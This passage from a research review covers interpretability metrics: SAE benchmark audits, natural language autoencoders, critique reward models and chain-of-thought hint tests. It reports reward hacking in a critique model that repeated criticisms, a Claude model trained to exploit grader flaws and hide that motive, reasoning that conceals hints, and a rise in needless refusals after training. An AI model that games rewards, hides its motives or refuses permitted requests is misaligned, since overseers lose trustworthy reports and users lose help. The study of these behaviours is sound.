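*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true features despite poor reconstruction, as in SAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit got even better at reconstruction, the proxy, and even worse at recovering the features, the actual goal. It was using accidental overlaps between features to lower its reconstruction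 error.

Chanin's second test uses this data to check the metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, measured how closely their latents matched the true features, and correlated this with artificial versions of the benchmark scores. For features within the SAEs' capacity, sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the settings. But on one version of the task it gave nearly every SAE more than 99% accuracy, so its scores barely separated the good ones. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, which should have scored highest, but at the standard setting SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

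Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be tested this way, because the artificial features have no words attached to them. The automated interpretability score, which is central to the experiments with random networks, therefore has no comparable check against known answers. The artificial data also assumes that every feature is a single direction, and it relies on guesses about the number of features and their overlap, since nobody knows either for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the test as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails under these favourable assumptions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. A metric that passes the test could still fail on a real model.

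### Following an SAE through training

For the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. A good metric should rise as an SAE learns. Most metrics did, but SCR and TPP could fall. The table shows these results beside the correlations from the artificial data.

| Metric and latents removed | Correlation with true features | Score during training |
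|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 | Rises for all four SAEs |
| TPP, 100 | +0.46 | Falls for all four |
| TPP, 500 | +0.60 | Falls for all four |
| SCR, 10 | +0.65 | Falls for two of four |
| SCR, 100 | −0.15 | Falls for all four |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 | Falls for all four |

None of these settings passes both tests. TPP falls with training at the settings where it is related to the true features, and rises only where it is not. SCR looks acceptable on the artificial data when it removes 10 latents, but at that setting the scores of both BatchTopK SAEs fell during training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

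More training might really make an SAE worse at separating concepts. This is plausible because Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs got worse at it as they got larger. It could explain the falling scores, but not SCR's strong negative correlation with the true features, because that result doesn't assume anything about training. The evidence against TPP is less clear, because TPP rose for three of the four SAEs when 20 latents were removed, the setting Karvonen and colleagues focused on. Another limitation is that all the training runs used a single language model.

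### Telling similar SAEs apart

Papers on new SAEs usually compare small variations on one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds, and computed 34 scores for them, including seven from SCR, one for each number of latents removed. Chanin then asked how much of the variation in each score came from the version, and how much from the seed or from when the score was measured.

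Only 7 of the 34 scores clearly separated the versions. Three measure reconstruction, one is the share of latents that are ever active, two are settings of sae-probes, and one is RAVEL's overall score. So the scores that best distinguish similar SAEs are mainly the kind that SAEBench was meant to move beyond, and the artificial data shows that reconstruction can favour the wrong design.

Chanin also measured how closely the metrics agree when ranking the SAEs, using a rank correlation that, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 to 1. The average over pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ a lot, but only 0.08 for the four similar versions. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten tended to disagree, with a correlation of −0.4. Each comparison included only four SAEs, so any single correlation is very rough.

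The low agreement is more likely to come from noise than from the metrics capturing different strengths, as metrics in a suite are meant to. On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner, but picking winners at random would produce this for about 13, so the nine cases don't add much evidence. The breakdown of the variation is more informative, because Chanin could detect no effect of the version for 15 scores.

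### What a suite inherits from its metrics

SAEBench protects against designs that reconstruct well and do nothing else well. The audit shows that it doesn't protect against faults in the metrics themselves, and adding more metrics can make some of these faults worse. If the four versions are equally good and the winner on each of the 15 scores with no detectable effect is random, the probability that a given version wins at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%. The real figure is lower because many of these scores are variations on the same test, but an author who wants to report a win can usually find one easily.

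SCR tends to give better SAEs lower scores when it removes 500 latents. Averaging the scores would reduce the noise but would not correct this bias.

The audit also weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on five of its eight metrics. Those five include SCR and TPP, and SCR was also one of the two metrics that had shown the clearest differences between designs. The case is still reasonably strong, because Matryoshka SAEs also did best on feature absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on the artificial data. But it rests on fewer independent results than the count of five suggests.

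Improving individual metrics may help more than adding new ones. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its 113 datasets and more careful classifier fitting, and suggests similar changes to the rest of the suite. New benchmarks also continue to appear, such as *CE-Bench* (2025), which evaluates interpretability through contrasts.

Even the most reliable metric can't replace the others. Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that every latent was active on the same texts as before but contributed some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE is useless as an account of the model's activations. Yet automated interpretability stayed at 0.790 and sae-probes at 0.881, because both depend only on when latents are active. The fault did show in RAVEL, which fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and in SCR, one of the two metrics Chanin advises against, which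 fell from 0.208 to about zero.

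## Explanations trained on a single reward

The scores in the previous section grade descriptions that a language model has already written. A score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earned the highest reward. Because the model learns to write whatever scores well, a gap between the score and real quality can affect every explanation it produces. Three projects from 2026 each used a different reward: how well a text lets a network rebuild an activation, how closely a critique matches a human one, and how well a stated rule predicts a model's behaviour.

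### Text that has to rebuild an activation

In May 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They work like sparse autoencoders, but with English text in place of the latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make both halves from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs an activation of its own. If h is the original activation, z is the text and ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation, then

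reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation and learns to favour those with the smallest error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest texts. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

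If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes after reading a passage and imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty helps preserve readability by discouraging the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

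### Evidence that the text becomes more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether better reconstruction means better explanations. In each test, a grader tried to infer facts about the original input or the model's behaviour from the NLA's text. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA rose from 83% to 86%.

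They also checked whether the verbalizer had learned to pass hidden information through odd word choices. If it had, paraphrasing its text should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing, shuffling the paragraphs and translating the text into French all lowered the FVE only slightly.

In another test, researchers changed the model's activations. After Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's real activation made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

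The most practical evidence comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and to hide this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. The auditor still failed most of the time, but the NLA's training reward had nothing to do with auditing, so the improvement can't come from training on that task.

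Some uses of NLAs have no known answer to check against. NLA text indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The rate of such indications fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that a state that merely registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The reward can't distinguish these accounts because it depends only on whether a text identifies the activation, and a text can do that while misdescribing what the activation does.

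### False details that may help the reconstructor

Some errors are easy to check, as when an NLA's text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about other details. Given a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Anthropic advises users to read for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, and to confirm findings by other methods.

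Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. One might have expected the reward to remove false claims over time, because when they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true one hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the results were noisy.

In experiments on smaller models, the claims became less accurate during training. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. They then trained a second NLA whose warm start used summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. At the end of training, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, but its FVE was 0.68, almost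 the same as the normal NLA's 0.70.

In a third variant, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, and it disappeared from the verbalizer's texts within 100 training steps. The reward removed the sentence because it was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to tell one activation from another. A false detail that varies with the input can help to tell them apart, and when it does, the reward does not discourage it.

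Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 on three open models, but any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support at least 76% of claims. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, Lek and colleagues' own Qwen NLA produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

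Later in 2026, a newcomer to an online forum posted an informal experiment on whether such wrong names could be useful to the reconstructor. The experimenter trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6-27B, which raised the NLA's FVE from 0.185 to 0.413. A language model judged that about 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's texts had no support in the input. The experimenter then rewrote 400 of the texts in two ways and passed both versions to the unchanged reconstructor. One version swapped names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind, such as Bing Maps for Stripe. The other kept these specifics and changed the topic and style.

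| What the rewrite changed | Change in FVE, new NLA | Change in FVE, Anthropic's released NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | −0.219 | −0.394 |
| Topic and style | −0.072 | −0.103 |

Swapping the specifics did about three to four times as much damage. The experimenter concluded that the details, though mostly false, carried most of the information. This is possible because a wrong name can still be informative. "James is alive" is false if the text says that Mike is alive, but it gives the reconstructor evidence that the text is about a living man with a common English name.

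However, the rewrite swapped true and false specifics together, so changing the true 10% may have caused much of the loss. Zhang and Turner give a reason to suspect this. NLA texts usually end with a paragraph about the last word of the input, and even the deliberately false summaries nearly always quoted this word correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. If the forum experiment's swaps changed the quoted last word, that alone could explain a large loss. A fairer test would swap only details known to be false.

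Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in texts from Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive, and concludes that the score depends mainly on the general gist. The two results may be compatible, because details could matter a lot together even if each hardly matters alone. For example, if a text names three kings of the same dynasty, replacing one leaves two that still indicate the dynasty, while replacing all three removes the clue.

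False details harm some readers more than others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a text with false claims can still help someone choose between rival accounts of what a model is doing, as long as the claims that distinguish those accounts are true. Someone who reads each sentence as a fact about the model will do much worse.

### Adding truth to the reward

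The forum experiment also tested a simple remedy, a fact-checking term in the reward. A program extracts names and numbers from the verbalizer's text, and the term is the share of them that appear in the original input. If the text mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake appears in the input, the term is 0.5.

Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE edged up from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new texts to the old ones 84% of the time. The same kind of panel had preferred the texts from the original reinforcement learning only 54.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

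This is encouraging, but one informal study of one model can't establish that the remedy works in general. The NLA it started from was much weaker than Anthropic's. The experimenter compared the trained NLA with its own earlier state and reported no control run in which training continued for 800 steps without the new term. The share of matches was both the target and the main measure of success, and a verbalizer can raise it by naming fewer things or by sticking to names that are easy to guess. An exact match also doesn't show that the surrounding sentence is true. The judges' preference is a partial check on this. The finding that most specifics are false is much better supported, since Zhang and Turner found the same on other models, as did Lek and colleagues.

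Dingeto had less success with a different extra reward, which was higher when the verbalizer made claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstruction reward instead of adding to it. They argue that a single best guess wastes information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the text correctly says "east or west". This rules out half the options, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess gets no closer and the text earns no extra reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help it remove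 the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" shows that the original pointed east.

With this reward, 72% of claims on Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, down from 84% with the original reward. On Gemma-3-12B, the share fell from 78% to 61%. The texts remained about as useful for answering questions. But most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require claims to be supported by the source either.

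### Critiques that imitate human ones

A reward can also compare an explanation with one written by a person. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that read two answers to a question, write a critique and choose the better answer. Developers usually train such models by rewarding the right choice, which a model can get half the time by guessing. Even strong models often chose correctly after writing a flawed critique, as in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

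Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for similarity to human critiques. They first compared several similarity measures with hand labels on 49 critiques. The most accurate was recall, the share of the human's criticisms that the model also made, which agreed with the labels 94% of the time. But when they used recall as a reward, the model wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance fell as the reward rose. If a person makes two criticisms and the model makes ten that include both, recall is perfect even if the other eight are irrelevant.

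The next version used F1, which combines recall with precision, as joint-F1 does on HotpotQA. In the same example, precision is 0.2 and F1 is only 0.33. But in longer training, the model learned to repeat the same criticisms. Its critiques became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while its choices became less accurate.

Repeating a matching criticism might help a model get the reward, which required an F1 above 0.5. Suppose the person makes two criticisms, and the model makes one that matches and one that doesn't. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so the model gets no reward. If it repeats the matching criticism eight more times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, which is enough for the reward.

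Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the judge to check for repeated arguments and by rewarding similarity only when the model chose the right answer. In the final version, the similarity reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which isn't the average of its seven scores.) Rewarding similarity even when the answer was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%. The similarity reward also made flawed critiques less common. But it doesn't test whether a critique gives the model's actual reason for its choice, because a model could learn to write what a person would say and decide on other grounds.

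### Rules that predict a model's behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model on a reward closer to faithfulness. They prompt the model to state a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests involving discrimination. Separately, they give it a request of that type and check whether its response fits the rule. They use this check, a version of simulatability, as the reward.

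A model can improve the fit between its stated rule and its behaviour by changing either one, so it can score well by becoming easier to describe. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knew this rule could predict the model's refusals perfectly, but the model would refuse a question about the history of the atomic bomb and might answer one about making nerve gas. They don't recommend this policy, but they consider an accurate statement of it useful because it would immediately show an auditor which harmless requests the model refuses and which dangerous ones it accepts. The reward measures only whether the description is accurate, so someone else has to judge whether the behaviour is good.

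Models often drifted towards the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response and predicts very little. A model that refused every request and said so would also get a perfect fit. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues prompt for rules that specify what the model will and won't write, and under what conditions. They score the fit with eight language-model jurors that follow different ethical theories, because the jurors should disagree about how to apply a vague rule. When training behaviour, they also reward the model for engaging with requests that its rule doesn't forbid.

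They tested this on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini had to predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing its rule. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the rule delivers:

gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Gemini is right 60% of the time without the rule and 90% with it, the gain is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Before training, the gain was −0.09, so the rules were slightly misleading. Training only the rules raised it to 0.81. In another test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

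One example shows how the rules improved. A user asked the model to search applicants' personal statements for signs that minority candidates might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original rule prohibited promoting discrimination, yet the model agreed to help. After training on rules alone, the model still agreed, but its rule now prohibited only extreme harms, such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, so the fit rose from 0 to 1. This narrowing probably explains part of the rise to 92%, because a model with ordinary safety training already refuses most requests for such things. The new rule is more accurate, and an auditor could infer from it that the model tolerates discriminatory requests. But the rule doesn't state this, and the model is no safer on that request.

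Training behaviour instead reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%, despite the reward for engagement.

### What the additions repaired

| Main reward | What it left unmeasured | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding an activation | Readability | Warm start and penalty for changes in style | Text stayed readable but became less well written |
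| Rebuilding an activation | Truth of details | Share of names and numbers found in the input | Rose from 0.12 to 0.42 in one informal run |
| Recall of human criticisms | Superfluous criticisms | Precision, through F1 | The model repeated criticisms in long training |
| F1 with human criticisms | Repetition | Instruction to the judge to check for it | The final version chose slightly more accurately |
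| Fit between rule and behaviour | Vagueness and needless refusal | Specific prompts, jurors and reward for engagement | Rules became more predictive, but behaviour training increased needless refusals |

The additions mostly fixed the fault their designers had already noticed. They worked best when they used information from outside the explanation, such as the input text or the right answer to a comparison. Dingeto's extra reward added no new information because it used the same reconstructor as the original, and the verbalizer learned to raise it without making better claims.

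Anything added to the reward also becomes part of the target, so checking whether it worked requires a measurement that is not used in training. When Pres and colleagues trained only behaviour in Self-CTRL, the jurors' scores rose, including on types of request left out of training. But for Gemini's predictions, which were not part of the reward, the gain from seeing the rules fell from −0.09 to −0.29.

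## Stated reasoning: one faithfulness figure, several judges

Self-CTRL prompts a model for general rules about its behaviour. Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step before each answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers hope to catch shortcuts and bad motives by reading this reasoning, but that works only if the reasoning is faithful. A common check, the hint test, reduces faithfulness to one percentage.

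### How the hint test works

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) illustrates the test with a question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash.

1. The model answers the plain question. It picks the Mississippian culture, which is correct.
2. The researchers add a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, and ask again.
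3. They keep the case only if the model switches to Hohokam.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the new reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. Reasoning that defers to the professor's choice passes. Reasoning that just asserts that the Hohokam built temple mounds fails.

faithfulness rate = switched cases that acknowledge the hint / all switched cases

With the professor hint, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model scored 7%. R1's score fell to 34% when the prompt contained a long argument for the suggested answer, 25% when a black square marked that answer, and almost zero when the user only asked whether it was sure. Chen and others, also in 2025, used six kinds of hint and reported 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

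### What the percentage leaves out

The test checks whether the reasoning mentions one known influence, not whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate. It also excludes every question on which the model's answer stayed the same.

Some switches also happen by chance. Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes in wording made models switch answers 1–5% of the time, compared with roughly 10–30% for the hints they studied. If a switch was accidental, reasoning that leaves out the hint is correct, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

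Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any account in words leaves out most of what a network computes, so omitting the hint doesn't make the rest false. They ran two other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other makes the model unlearn the content of one step at a time. For one small Llama model, at least half of the failed cases they could test by unlearning passed that test.

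They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Suppose the probability of "Hohokam" is 0.1 with the plain question and the original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Keeping the plain question but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint instead raises it to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning does affect the answer, but that doesn't make it honest, because an invented argument for Hohokam would also make that answer more likely.

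Their third argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 answers per question from a small Gemma model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90%, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentioned the hint at random 13% of the time would reach about the same figure, and a user normally sees only one answer.

### The same cases under three classifiers

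Even for the narrow question of whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, the result depends on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same cases. The data came from a companion study, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) from nine families, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions, of which 300 came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young asked each question without a hint and then with each of five written hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer:

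- **Sycophancy:** a Stanford professor believes this is the answer.
- **Consistency:** the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation.
- **Metadata:** tags attached to the question list this as the answer key.
- **Grader:** the automated grading system expects this answer.
- **Unethical:** someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.

The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The simplest classifier searches the reasoning for 38 patterns, such as "professor said", and passes 74.4% of the cases. The second, which Young calls the pipeline, runs the same search and sends cases without a match to three language models, which vote. It passes 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judges every case itself and passes 69.7%. (The paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82% for the keyword search, so one of its tables must contain an error. The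 figures for the other two classifiers are consistent.)

The voting models and Sonnet received the same instructions to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it to reach the answer. Reasoning that mentioned the hint but then checked the answer independently did not count as load-bearing.

For DeepSeek-R1, the three classifiers give faithfulness rates of 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, all far above the 39% that Chen and others reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that Sonnet applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The mix of hints also affects the overall rate. On the professor hint alone, Sonnet classified 62.1% of R1's cases as faithful, close to the 59% that Chua and Evans found.

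### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers that pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges read the same 100 pieces of reasoning and each passes 90. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pass about 81 and both fail about 1, so they would agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 90, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

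The correction can be large. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their hand labels 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. However, it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of the cases it passed were real ones. If all these figures come from the same sample, κ is only about 0.2. (They repeated their main tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint at all, and their conclusions held.)

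Young's comparison of the pipeline with Sonnet gives:

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline passes | Sonnet passes | Passed only by pipeline | Passed only by Sonnet | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
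| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

The κ of 0.06 in the sycophancy row mostly reflects a difference in strictness between the two classifiers. The pipeline passes 97% of cases and Sonnet passes 54%. With pass rates that far apart, κ can't exceed about 0.064, however closely the verdicts are related. The pipeline passes nearly everything Sonnet passes, plus 883 other cases. Only 2 cases pass with Sonnet alone, whereas about 30 would if the verdicts were unrelated.

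The grader row has the highest κ and almost equal pass rates (80.6% and 77.7%), yet the classifiers disagree on 543 cases, in both directions. A difference in strictness can't explain this. Either at least one classifier is making ordinary mistakes, or they differ in some other way. You can't see these disagreements by comparing only the pass rates.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young argues that the classifiers measure different things. For example, a model's reasoning might mention that the professor suggested B, analyse the chemistry and conclude that the analysis also leads to B. The keyword search classifies this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

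This explanation fits the sycophancy cases well. The keyword search alone accounts for 96.8 of the pipeline's 97.3 percentage points, so the comparison is effectively between a test for mentioning the hint and a test for relying on it. The explanation fits the metadata cases less well. Reasoning that relies openly on a hint should also mention it, yet 297 cases passed only with Sonnet. In Young's example, the reasoning includes the claim that an answer fits "the expected format". No keyword matches this phrase, but Sonnet counts it as a reference to the hint. Either the search missed a paraphrase or Sonnet overinterpreted a vague phrase. Young also gave the classifiers different amounts of text, cutting the reasoning to 4,000 characters for the voting models and 8,000 for Sonnet.

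Which test is better depends on its purpose. Someone monitoring a model may only need to learn that a hint was present, so a mention is enough, but it doesn't explain why the model chose B. The model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, which is a good reason for Sonnet to fail the explanation. The mention test is also easier to game, because a model that learned to repeat its whole prompt would always pass.

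The faithfulness figure also depends on which text the judge reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which classifier is more accurate. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, on about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On the scale used for detection and fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5, the judge scored 0.83 when the model's answer was correct and 0.68 when it was wrong. All of Young's hints point to wrong answers, so the hint test may be using judges where they are less reliable.

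### Rankings that depend on the judge and the average

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%, largely because Sonnet passes only 24.2% of Qwen's sycophancy cases. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with so few models the plausible range is 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across both classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

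Even with the same judge, the ranking can change depending on how cases are weighted. Young's overall figures count every case equally, so hints that cause more switches have more influence. If every hint type counts equally instead, Qwen3.5-27B ranks third under Sonnet's verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B drops from second to fifth. The same set of answers can therefore place Qwen3.5-27B first, third or seventh, and a developer advertising its faithfulness could choose which rank to report.

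### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, May 2026) proposed measuring three properties of reasoning separately, without designing a new hint for each task. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low. (This applies the idea behind ERASER's score for highlighted words to whole chains of reasoning.)
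- **Completeness:** once someone has read the reasoning, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer, so the shared information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. A hidden hint violates this.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model settles on an answer and then makes up a justification, a reader may be able to infer the answer from that justification, but the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

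To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a separate model and compute its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties they tried two approaches. The first hides part of the text from the model as it answers and measures how far its answer probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Here p is the set of probabilities the model gives with all the text visible, and q is the set it gives with part of the text hidden. Suppose there are two options and the model gives "Hohokam" a probability of 0.9. If hiding the reasoning lowers this to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probability drops only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04, and the reasoning seems less necessary. Hiding the prompt instead of the reasoning measures completeness, and there a smaller shift is better.

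The second approach measures how sensitive the answer is to each token, as the gradient method for highlighted words does, then adds up the results for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer itself. If the prompt accounts for 30% of the total, the reasoning for 60% and the answer for 10%, the completeness measure is 0.3 (lower is better) and the necessity measure is 0.6 (higher is better).

### A necessity measure that pointed the wrong way

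Jia and colleagues checked their measures against the hint test, with four language models as judges. Among cases where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. A good measure should therefore rank Qwen above DeepSeek, as sufficiency and both gradient measures did. The KL measure of necessity also clearly separated the models, but it ranked DeepSeek higher.

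They attribute this to an unspecified bias in the measure. One possible reason is that the hint is in the prompt, so a model can still read it and give the same answer when its reasoning is removed. The reasoning then looks unnecessary, even if the model had openly credited the hint.

Angdembay and colleagues found a similar reversal with human labels. One score in their benchmark is the average change in the answer's probability when each reasoning step is deleted in turn. Larger changes are supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. On about 630 examples, the score ranked faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, whereas a made-up justification may no longer support the answer once a step is removed.

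### Choosing measures by their results

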